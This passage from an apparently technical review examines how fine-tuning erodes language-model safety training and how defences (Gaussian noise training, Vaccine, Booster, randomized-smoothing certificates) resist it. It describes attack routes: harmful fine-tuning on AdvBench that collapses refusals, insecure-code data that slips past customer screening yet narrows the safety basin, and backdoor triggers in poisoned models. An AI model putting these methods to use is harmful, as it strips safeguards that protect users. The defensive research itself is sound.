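where S is the test score and τ is the largest acceptable average drop. If τ is 0.05, the programming figures suggest a basin at σ = 0.002 but not at 0.003, where the drop is 0.08. They come from one random direction, so they only approximate the average in the definition. This definition is also the starting point for the paper's certificates.

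The basin grew with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B barely had one, and the 32B model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. But some of the paper's noise scales are hard to reconcile. In one test, more than 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a scale of 0.01, ten times the limit the paper gives elsewhere. The experiments may use different units.

**The worst direction.** Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging δ with the same length as the random noise. All four scores fell to their lowest value at the smallest scale plotted. The drop looks abrupt, but even the smallest scale may be a large change. A scale of 0.0005, the spacing used for the programming scores, moves the weights of a 7-billion-weight model a distance of about 42. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam would need about 50 steps in a straight line to go that far. If the worst-case plots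 use the same spacing, they don't show how quickly the scores fall during the first few steps of an attack.

**Fine-tuning directions.** Here δ points from the original weights to those of a fine-tuned model, again stretched to the length of the noise. Chen and colleagues compared three cases:

- The developer's own later version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on similar data. Safety held up about as well as under random noise.
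- A model trained for one epoch on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The basin was narrower and its sides steeper.
- A model trained for ten steps on AdvBench. Safety collapsed quickly as the model learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", but general knowledge, mathematics and programming were unaffected.

Harmful fine-tuning therefore moves the model in a direction that is close to the worst for safety but not bad for anything else, which is exactly what an attacker wants. The collapse may look somewhat steeper than it would on new requests, because the training examples and the safety test both come from AdvBench.

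A harmful direction can come from data that contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also used data from Betley and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. They computed one gradient from the insecure code and another from secure solutions to the same tasks, then moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along each. The model kept its general knowledge equally well in both directions, but its safety basin was much narrower along the insecure-code direction. A provider who screens customers' data for dangerous requests would probably let such code through.

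### Why scores form plateaus

When a model always picks its most likely next token, a small change in probabilities affects the answer only if it changes which token is on top. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one leads by 3 in log-odds. The ordinary prediction loss is log(1 + e⁻³), or 0.049, and the test awards one point. As noise changes the lead, the loss responds immediately, but the score doesn't:

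| Lead of the correct answer | Prediction loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0 |

A benchmark score averages many such questions. If most correct answers lead the alternatives by a wide margin, a little noise hardly changes the score, but the score drops quickly once the noise is large enough to change many of those answers. Programming probably declines earlier than general knowledge because one wrong token can ruin a whole program, whereas a multiple-choice question depends on a single letter.

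Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold does not fully explain the plateau. They asked nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, with no randomness in token selection. All nine refused, though their wording differed and some offered advice on protecting data instead. The noise was evidently large enough to change individual tokens without changing the outcome. However, this was only one prompt, and a judge that accepts any refusal introduces another threshold.

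The choice of measure may also explain why Chen and colleagues disagree with Peng and colleagues, who found that general ability peaks at the original weights and declines gradually away from them. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier paper's likelihood-based scoring, and their own plots are also smooth when they score by likelihood. This explanation can apply only to the results on general ability, because Peng and colleagues measured safety by searching the answers for refusal phrases, and their safety results did show a step.

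Plateaus matter for defence because fine-tuning follows the gradient of the prediction loss, not the test score, and the loss still slopes in the middle of a basin. An attacker can therefore move steadily towards the edge while the model still gets a perfect score on every safety test. In the two-answer example, reducing the lead from 3 to 0.5 removes most of it but leaves the score unchanged.

### The Gaussian-augmented optimizer

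To widen the basins, Chen and colleagues train on the smoothed loss. Their Gaussian-augmented optimizer, GO, adds noise to the weights during ordinary language-model training:

1. Take a batch of texts.
2. Draw a noise vector for each text, with standard deviation σ on every weight.
3. Compute the gradient of the prediction loss on each text at the weights plus its noise vector.
4. Add up the gradients and pass them to a standard optimizer such as Adam, which updates the weights without the noise.

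The total computation is about the same as in ordinary training and half that of SAM. Separate noise for each text makes a batch harder to process together, because the texts no longer share one set of weights. Using one noise vector for the whole batch avoids this but gives a less steady gradient.

Chen and colleagues tested GO on a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights. They trained it from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with σ = 0.01, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca with Adam and no noise. The question was how much worse the model became at predicting OpenWebText. After 300,000 steps of initial training, the results were:

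| Initial training | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a standard version of Adam | 2.94 | 3.49 | 0.55 |
| GO | 2.97 | 3.37 | 0.40 |

The GO model started slightly behind the AdamW model and forgot roughly a quarter less. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell by 5.6 points with AdamW and 4.6 with GO. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fine-tuning lowered each model's accuracy by less than half a point, and the AdamW model remained about two points ahead.

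A second experiment used shorter runs of 40,000 steps and added SAM with radii (ρ) of 0.1 and 1.0. Chen and colleagues first applied random noise to the finished models. At the largest noise scale, 0.035, the loss was 3.52 for GO, 5.01 for SAM with ρ = 1.0 and 7.41 for AdamW. GO had the lowest loss, as expected, because it trains on this kind of noise.

Fine-tuning is a fairer test. The next comparison gives the loss on OpenWebText after the weights have moved a given distance in training on C4, another collection of web pages. The paper states distances as multiples of the square root of the number of weights, and they are converted here to ordinary length:

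| Distance | AdamW | SAM, ρ = 1.0 | GO, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| 0.6 | 3.51 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| 1.1 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| 1.7 | 6.26 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| 2.3 | 7.13 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| 2.8 | 7.71 | 5.86 | 5.35 |
| 3.9 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Both defences led to far less forgetting than AdamW at first. SAM did better than GO up to a distance of 2.3, after which GO did better. The pattern was similar for fine-tuning on mathematics, where SAM led up to 1.7, and on code, where it led up to 2.3.

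The shorter distances are probably more relevant. C4 is much like OpenWebText, so ordinary training on it should not produce a loss of 8.5, which is not far from the 10.8 of a model that guesses uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary. The larger distances may come from an unusually aggressive run, or from extending a fine-tuning step well past the point where training would stop. In the 300,000-step experiment, real fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GO's loss by 0.40. The shorter GO run reached that increase on Alpaca at a distance of about 1.8, close to where the ranking reverses.

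Chen and colleagues also tried few settings. SAM did better with a radius of ρ = 1.0 than with 0.1 at most distances, so an even larger radius might have worked better. For GO, they tried only one noise scale. However, they gave every method the same number of steps, which allowed SAM twice the computation.

#### Noise as a predictor of forgetting

Chen and colleagues claim that the damage from random noise is an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. They reason that fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, so it should do less harm than random noise. Their measurements contradict this if the two changes have the same length. At a scale of 0.035, the noise vector for this model is about 394 long, and it raised GO's loss by 0.41. Moving 3.9 in the C4 direction, a hundredth of the distance, raised it by 3.58. If the loss were quadratic, its curvature in the C4 direction would be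 nearly 90,000 times the average over random directions.

Good tolerance of noise is not enough to show that a model will keep its skills. GO tolerated noise better than AdamW and also forgot less, but the same experiment found a different result for continuous dropout, which multiplies a model's activations by random factors during training. Under the largest noise, the model trained with the milder dropout setting had a loss of 4.97, close to the 5.01 for SAM with ρ = 1.0. The dropout model also tolerated noise much better than AdamW, but after fine-tuning on mathematics to the greatest distance, its loss was 11.79, compared with 7.64 for AdamW and 5.88 for SAM.

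#### What the test leaves out

GO has so far been tested only against forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning of a small model, GPT-2. No experiment in the paper or its appendices fine-tunes a GO-trained model on harmful data, and GPT-2 could not have supported such a test because it had no safety training to lose.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a wider basin makes a model harder to teach, and found that the GO model learned Alpaca at nearly the same rate as the AdamW model. This is good for customers, but it also gives some cause for concern, because the GO model may learn to comply with harmful requests just as quickly as the AdamW model.

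### Why noise can beat SAM here and lose to it in unlearning

Fan and colleagues found SAM particularly effective against relearning, and random smoothing fell further behind it as the attack went on. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, noise overtook SAM as fine-tuning went on. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning relates differently to the protected loss in each case.

A relearning attacker trains on the forgotten material, so every step aims to undo the unlearning. SAM prepares the model for such a step, while noise training covers all directions. Someone who fine-tunes on C4 or Alpaca is not trying to make the model worse at OpenWebText. Forgetting is a side effect, and the weights move only partly in a harmful direction. If they move mostly along the sharpest direction of the old loss, only the largest curvature matters, and SAM is designed to reduce it. If the movement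 is spread over many directions, the smaller curvatures matter too, and noise training reduces the sum of all the curvatures. The movement caused by fine-tuning on C4 is far from random, but it may be spread widely enough for the sum to matter.

The size of the perturbations may explain why SAM is better close to the original weights. SAM's radius of 1.0 covers only the first part of the fine-tuning path. GO's noise has a typical length of 113, so GO trains the model at points much further away, although the noise moves the weights only about 0.01 along any one direction.

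GO also trained for much longer, with 40,000 steps compared with 125 in the unlearning experiment, and its model had less than a fiftieth as many weights. Noise flattens a loss slowly, so smoothing might do better in unlearning if developers ran it for longer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train one model with GO and another with SAM, give both the same safety training, and then fine-tune each once on harmless data and once on harmful data.

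### Perturbing in the harmful direction

Other defences for safety training use perturbations chosen to be as damaging as possible. They were designed for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider prepares the model once, before seeing any customer's data.

#### Vaccine

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) trained Llama2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on a sentiment-classification task with varying shares of harmful examples. As the share increased, the attention layers' outputs for the same safety prompts moved further from their values before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a provider who checked only that accuracy would miss the loss of safety. Huang and colleagues call the movement harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it causes the loss of safety. Drift and loss of safety rise together, which is consistent with the conjecture but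 does not prove it.

Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing while its activations move. If δ is the set of shifts added to the layers' outputs, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta, \delta)$$

where the loss is low when the model gives safe answers. In each training step, a first pass finds the gradient of this loss with respect to every layer's output. The method scales the gradients to a total length of ρ, adds them to the outputs in a second pass, and updates the weights with the result. This is SAM with the perturbation moved from the weights to the activations, and it needs no harmful answers to train on.

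Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8% compared with standard safety training, and reduced accuracy on customers' tasks by up to 1.8%. Vaccine also uses a lot of GPU memory because it stores gradients and perturbations for every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) proposes perturbing only selected layers to reduce this.

#### Booster

Booster, a later method from the same group, perturbs the weights and does use harmful examples. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe its training step, which imitates an attack. It computes the gradient $g_h$ of the prediction loss on harmful answers, moves the weights a distance ε in the direction that lowers this loss, and computes the gradient again. Calling the second gradient $\tilde g_h$ and the ordinary safety gradient $g_s$, the update follows

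$$g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

The term in brackets is the gradient, with the direction of the step held fixed, of

$$\ell_h(\theta) - \ell_h\!\left(\theta - \epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\|g_h\|}\right) \approx \epsilon\,\|g_h\|$$

This is how far one attack step lowers the harmful loss. Booster therefore looks for weights from which an attacker progresses slowly at first. The expression on the right is SAM's gradient penalty applied to the attacker's loss instead of the defender's. SAM in unlearning assumes that the forget loss is the opposite of the attacker's loss. Booster avoids that assumption, but only if its harmful examples resemble the attacker's. Its penalty is also local, like SAM's.

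The defences perturb different things:

| Method | What it moves during training | Direction | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | Weights | Random | 1 |
| Vaccine | Activations | Towards losing the safe answers | 2 |
| Booster | Weights | Towards learning the harmful answers | 3 |
| Vaccine and Booster combined | Both | Both harmful directions | 4 |

#### The hybrid defence

Akram and colleagues combined the two under the name VaccineBooster. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 safe examples and another 1,000 harmful ones for the Booster term. They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on 500 harmful examples with nothing else mixed in. Before the attack every version of the model refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards:

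| Defence | Prompts refused | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |
| Combined, first run | 20% | 0.315 |
| Combined, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

The moderation score from OpenAI's content filter runs from 0 to 1, with lower values for safer text. Akram and colleagues see signs of a trade-off between perturbing the activations, which makes answers less harmful, and the Booster term, which preserves refusals.

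The evidence for the second half of this is very weak. With ten prompts, the refusal rate can only change in steps of 10 percentage points, and two runs of the combined method with identical settings differed by two refusals. Akram and colleagues point out that the gap between 50% and 20% is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The refusal rate stayed between 30% and 40% when λ was changed from 0.0001 to 0.1. At the default settings, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the Booster term is a tiny correction. The difference $g_h - \tilde g_h$ is roughly ε times the Hessian of the harmful loss multiplied by the attack direction, so the curvature enters the update with a factor of λε = 0.0001.

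The first half has slightly better support. The combined method's moderation scores differed by only 0.014 between runs, and both were well below those of its two components. Raising the strength of the activation perturbation from 2 to 4 lowered the score further, to 0.221. Akram and colleagues give each layer a perturbation of the full length, whereas Vaccine divides one length among all the layers, so this strength is not comparable with Vaccine's ρ. Across 32 layers, their setting of 2 gives a total length of about 11.

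The refusal count is also flawed because it treats any answer containing "illegal", "unethical" or "harmful" as a refusal, so an answer that warns the user and then explains how to commit the crime would count as a refusal. Akram and colleagues found a related problem in their keyword measure of harm, which can fall after a successful attack because refusals contain many of the listed words.

They also left out a model with ordinary safety training, so we cannot tell from their results how much any of the defences helped. Even the model with the best defence refused only half as often after one epoch of fine-tuning on 500 examples.

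## How to compute a certificate for a change of weights

A certificate depends on the overlap between the distributions of noisy models before and after a change of weights. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly what a given overlap guarantees. Their proof is for image classifiers with noise added to the pixels, but it applies almost unchanged to noise added to the weights.

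### The original certificate for inputs

Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier f give the wrong label. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the image x and returns the label that f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\left(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)$$

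Suppose that under this noise f gives label A with probability $p_A$ and no other label with probability above $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps label A for every change of the image shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two labels, $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

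The proof for two labels, writing p for $p_A$, goes as follows:

1. Fix a change δ. The noisy versions of the original image form a cloud centred on x, and those of the altered image form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ.
2. All we know about f is that it gives label A on at least a share p of the first cloud. Among all classifiers that meet this condition, look for the one that gives label A on the smallest share of the second cloud. The real f cannot do worse than that.
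3. The worst classifier should give label A at points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, proves that it should rank all points by the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first, and take the lowest until they make up a share p of the first cloud.
4. At a point z this ratio is $\exp\left(\left(2\delta^\top(z - x) - \|\delta\|^2\right)/2\sigma^2\right)$, which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
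5. For label A to cover a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from x in the direction of δ. The centre of the second cloud is further along by ‖δ‖, so label A covers a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of that cloud.
6. This share is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might be the flat-boundary classifier. If f has a flat boundary, the certified radius is exactly the distance from the input to that boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance the input can move without changing the smoothed label. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the smoothed label is the same for every input, but the certified radius at one point is arbitrarily small.

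On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and its label was certified correct within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. With more noise, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and the label was certified correct within a radius of 3 for 12% of images.

### Noise on inputs, training data and weights

The proof does not require x to be an image. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for general noise distributions and applies it to the labels of a training set. Chen and colleagues explain that what the certificate covers depends on where the noise is added. Adding noise to the input certifies an answer against small changes to that input. Adding noise to the training data certifies the outcome of training against tampering with part of the dataset. Adding noise to the weights certifies a finished model's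 score against later changes to those weights, including those made by fine-tuning.

The first two are awkward to apply to language models, as He, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* when they tried to defend against backdoors. In this attack, the attacker publishes a poisoned model that misbehaves when a trigger appears in the text. Ideally, the user would fine-tune many copies of the model on differently randomized training data, randomize the text to be classified, and take a vote among the copies. Because this takes too much compute, He, Yin and colleagues fine-tune one model with Gaussian noise on its top ten layers and then make 20 noisy copies of it for the vote. They also search the text for likely triggers and randomize those passages the most.

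The noise on the weights helped. With BERT, a small language model, removing it raised the success rate of the strongest attack on a sentiment task from 45.1% to 51.1%. But the certificate covers changes to a share of the tokens in the text, about 35% on average for that task, rather than a distance in weight space. The proof also assumes that the poisoned weights do no harm until a trigger appears, meaning that the smoothed model agrees with a clean model on every text without one.

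### Two bounds on the smoothed score

For a certificate on the weights, the quantity to protect is a benchmark score S(θ) between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The smoothed score is its average over the noise:

$$S_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[S(\theta + \varepsilon)\right]$$

Let p be the smoothed score of the original model, and let fine-tuning change its weights by δ. Chen and colleagues give two lower bounds on the smoothed score afterwards:

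$$S_\sigma(\theta + \delta) \ \ge\ p - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

$$S_\sigma(\theta + \delta) \ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first bound limits the slope of the smoothed score, and its proof starts from the derivative-free formula for the gradient of a smoothed loss. Applied to a score, the formula gives the slope along a direction v of length one as

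$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v^\top\varepsilon)\,S(\theta + \varepsilon)\right]$$

The number vᵀε is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Since S lies between 0 and 1, the average of S·vᵀε is largest when S is 1 wherever vᵀε is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. That largest average is σ/√(2π). Dividing it by σ² shows that the slope is at most 1/(√(2π)σ), or about 0.4/σ. This bound is called a Lipschitz constant.

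The second bound is step 5 of the image proof with weights in place of pixels. In each trial, we draw a noisy copy of the model, ask it a random question from the benchmark and mark the answer as a success or failure. The probability of success is the smoothed score, and the proof works for random outcomes as well as fixed ones. Cohen and colleagues credit the general form of the result to later papers, including *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

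The second bound is never weaker than the first, because it takes the starting score into account. At a score of 0.5, both allow a slope of 0.4/σ. At 0.9 the second allows only 0.18/σ, and at 0.99, 0.03/σ. When the score is close to 1, few noisy copies fail, and a small change of weights cannot make failures much more common.

Neither bound requires any knowledge of the network. Both hold even if, without noise, a tiny change of weights would make its score collapse. The proofs assume only that the score lies between 0 and 1 and that the noise is Gaussian. The overlap between the distributions of noisy weights before and after the change depends only on ‖δ‖/σ, so the bounds contain no term for the number of weights, the architecture, the training data or the optimizer that produced δ. The drawback is that the bounds have to hold for the worst possible function, which may be much more fragile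 than the actual model.

#### A ceiling for unlearned knowledge

Chen and colleagues apply the bounds to a score that should stay high. After unlearning, the developer wants accuracy on the forbidden questions to stay low. Applying the second bound to one minus the accuracy gives a ceiling. If q is the smoothed accuracy before the attack, then afterwards it is at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

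For four-choice questions this ceiling rises quickly. A model that guesses has q = 0.25. The ceiling is 0.43 after a move of length σ/2 and 0.63 after one of length σ, which is almost the accuracy of the original Zephyr model on the WMDP biology questions. Once the weights had moved slightly more than σ, the certificate for a perfectly unlearned Zephyr would no longer rule out a full return to that accuracy.

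A certificate of this kind can also easily be misleading, because any model performs at chance with enough noise, whether or not it has unlearned anything. A developer who certifies forgetting would have to show that the noisy model can still do useful work.

#### Changes to the prompt

A certificate on the weights also covers some changes to the prompt. A language model first looks up each token in a matrix of weights and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Swapping one token for another has roughly the same effect as overwriting the first token's embedding with the second's. Chen and colleagues therefore replace ‖δ‖ in the second bound with the distance between the two embeddings. For several swaps, they use the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

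They call this a heuristic analysis, not a full certificate. Few swaps are small enough for it to be useful. The examples they give are adding or removing a word's leading space and swapping certain punctuation marks and special tokens. The analysis does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request or changes how the text splits into tokens.

### Estimating the smoothed score

Nobody can calculate the smoothed score of a language model exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling:

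1. Choose a benchmark, a way to judge the answers, and a noise scale σ.
2. Draw a noise vector with standard deviation σ on every weight and add it to the model.
3. Pick a random question from the benchmark, let the noisy model answer, and record a success or a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 n times and count the successes, x.
5. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the true success rate.
6. Use it as p in the second bound.

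For step 5, Chen and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the success rate at which a count as high as x would just be too lucky to believe:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{lower}}\right) = \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

X is the number of successes in n independent trials, and γ is the permitted probability of error, split equally between a lower and an upper bound on the true success rate. With n set to 100,000 and γ to 0.01, there is at most a 0.5% chance that the lower bound is above the true rate. A lower bound of 0.9 requires about 90,240 successes. The method uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a Gaussian approximation.

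The number of trials matters mainly for models that almost never fail. With 1,000 trials and the same share of successes, the lower bound drops from 0.9 to about 0.875, which shortens the certified radius by only a tenth. But if the score has to stay above one half, a model that succeeds in every trial can't get a radius above 2.6σ from 1,000 trials, or 3.9σ from 100,000. Even a model that never fails would need more than 18 million trials to get a radius of 5σ.

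The trials must also be independent. Answers from the same noisy copy tend to succeed or fail together, so the Clopper-Pearson bound would be too optimistic if each copy answered all 520 AdvBench requests. Using a new copy for every request would avoid this, but changing billions of weights each time is slow. One safe alternative is to treat each copy's average score as a single observation and use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent numbers between 0 and 1. With 192 copies, or about 100,000 answers, this puts the lower bound 0.12 below the observed average, compared with 0.002 with Clopper-Pearson if every answer were treated as independent.

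Trying several noise scales σ and reporting the largest radius causes a similar problem, because each attempt is another chance for the count to be high by chance alone. Cohen and colleagues avoid a related error with images by using 100 samples to guess the label and a separate 100,000 to estimate its probability. For weights, a developer could choose σ on a small trial run and then draw new samples for the certificate.

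#### Averages and single answers

Many noisy copies of an image classifier can vote on a label. There is no obvious way to vote on free text, so a user of a smoothed language model would normally get an answer from a single noisy copy, while the certificate covers only the average over copies. A smoothed refusal rate of 0.9 might mean that the model always complies with a tenth of the harmful requests, or that it complies with every request a tenth of the time. In the second case, if each answer used fresh noise, someone who sent the same request 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one harmful answer.

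Chen and colleagues report that a single noisy copy of the model scores about the same as an average over many. They also give a theorem that the score of one copy is unlikely to fall far below the average. The theorem requires a limit on how fast the unsmoothed score can change with the weights. If the model's answers are deterministic, the score is a count of successes and changes in jumps, so there is no such limit and the theorem gives no guarantee.

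### A worked radius

Chen and colleagues report that with σ = 0.003 the smoothed safety score of Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench is at least 0.9. The two bounds then guarantee the following scores after fine-tuning:

| Distance moved | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

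If the weights move by 0.003, which equals σ, the first bound is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the second is Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28), or 0.61.

Solving the second bound for the distance gives the certified radius for any level t that the score must not fall below:

$$R_t = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right)$$

For t = 0.5 the radius is 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038. A threshold of one half is natural for a classifier with two labels, because the majority changes there, but it is arbitrary for refusals, and a model that complies with half of all harmful requests is hardly safe. If the refusal rate has to stay above 0.8, the radius shrinks to 0.0013.

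A radius of 0.0038 is tiny for a model with 7 billion weights. Changing around 4,000 weights near 0.01 by one bfloat16 rounding step each would move the model that distance. Every fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights further.

The noise vector is about 250 long, or 65,000 times the certified radius. The radius is so much smaller because an attacker can put the whole length of δ into the worst direction, so the radius has to be comparable to the noise in one direction, which is about 0.003.

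The paper is inconsistent about σ. The main text gives 0.003 for this result, but an appendix gives 0.03 for the same part of the paper and describes a test at 0.01. At 0.03, the radius would be 0.038, ten times as large. The smaller value seems more likely, since Qwen2.5-7B solved no programming problems at a noise scale of 0.006. However, a model might still refuse requests at noise levels where it can no longer write working programs.

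### The trade-off between noise and accuracy

If p stayed the same, doubling σ would double the certified radius. In practice more noise makes the model worse, so p falls. The programming scores that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B show how the two effects combine. They come from a single random direction, so the radii below are only illustrative:

| Noise scale σ | Share of problems solved | Radius for staying above one half |
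|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.0012 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.0022 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.0026 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | none |

When σ rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the radius nearly doubles and the model solves almost as many problems. From 0.003 to 0.004, the radius hardly grows, but the model solves 6 percentage points fewer problems. At 0.005, nothing can be certified. The certificate applies only while the model runs with noise, so users always get the weaker performance. The noise that protects one skill also affects the others, so a provider who certified refusals at a high σ could end up with a model that refuses reliably but can no longer program.

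Training can improve the trade-off by raising the score at a given σ. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images for this reason, and the Gaussian-augmented optimizer does the equivalent for weights. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* trains on images chosen to make the smoothed classifier err, which substantially increased certified robustness. The equivalent for weights would be to find changes that damage the smoothed model and train against them, much as SAM does for the ordinary model. Each step would need several noisy copies, so this would take more computation than either method alone.

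### Certified watermarks

Certificates for changes of weights were used to protect a watermark in an image classifier before they were applied to language models (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022, *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*). The owner trains the model to give chosen labels to a secret set of trigger images, such as photographs with text printed over them. If a suspect model gives the same labels, it is probably a stolen copy. A thief will try to remove the watermark by fine-tuning, just as an attacker tries to remove a language model's refusals.

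An earlier method computed the smallest change of weights that would remove a watermark, but its test network had only 150 hidden neurons. Smoothing worked on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with millions of weights.

To check for the watermark, the owner adds noise to many copies of the suspicious model and takes the median of their accuracies on the trigger images. Bansal and colleagues use the median instead of the mean, but the bound has the same origin. Let $h_q(\theta)$ be the accuracy that a share q of the noisy copies fall below. Then for every change δ shorter than ε,

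$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \ \ge\ h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(\theta)$$

For ε = σ, Φ(−1) is about 16%, so the median accuracy of the noisy copies after the attack can't be lower than their 16th percentile before it. To estimate that percentile, the owner draws 10,000 noisy copies of the original model and sorts their accuracies. The owner then takes a value slightly below the 16th percentile of this sample to allow for sampling error.

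Percentiles would also help with the single-copy problem in language models. Suppose 99% of noisy copies refuse at least 85% of harmful requests. After the weights move a distance σ, at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or 91%, of the copies would still refuse that many. A certificate on the mean cannot provide this kind of guarantee about individual copies.

To embed the watermark, the owner trains on the trigger images with noise on the weights. Bansal and colleagues found that adding strong noise at once made training unstable, so they went through 20 noise levels, from weak to strong, and averaged the gradient over 100 draws at each. They trained normally for the first five epochs to recover some of the accuracy that the watermark cost. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary test accuracy and the certified accuracy on the trigger images were:

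| σ | Test accuracy | Radius 0.6 | Radius 0.8 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.0% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% | 100% | 97% | 63% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 84.2% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |

Test accuracy was 89.3% without noise in training. Raising σ from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered test accuracy by less than 2 points and made the certificate much stronger, but the same training settings failed at σ = 1.5.

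These radii are hundreds of times larger than the 0.0038 for Qwen, partly because the noisy copies of a watermarked model can be useless for everything except checking the trigger images. The owner adds noise only for that check, and ordinary users run the model without it. A provider who wants to certify refusals has to give its users the noisy model, so it can't use such large values of σ.

Even so, fine-tuning soon moves the weights out of the certified region. In the first epoch on CIFAR-10, it moved them a distance of 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 20 at 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the attacks they tested would take between 0.03 and 0.3 epochs to leave the region. They argue that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless anyway, because the worst change of that length reduces the classifier to guessing. This argument is unconvincing because a thief doesn't choose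 the change that ruins the model, and fine-tuned classifiers stay useful at much greater distances.

The watermark often survived outside the certified region. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate, the check with noise still gave 100% accuracy on the trigger images. But every trigger image had the same label, so a noisy copy of the model that gave every image that label would also have scored 100%. Without noise, accuracy fell to 10.9%, compared with 14.1% for an ordinary watermark. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 labels, the same attack removed the watermark completely, with or without noise in the check.

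## What the certificate covers in a real fine-tuning run

Chen and colleagues measured how far several changes moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The shortest move, in a brief run on harmful requests from AdvBench, was 0.071. The certified radius is about 0.0038 if the smoothed refusal rate starts at 0.9 and has to stay above one half. To cover the harmful run, a provider would need a noise scale of

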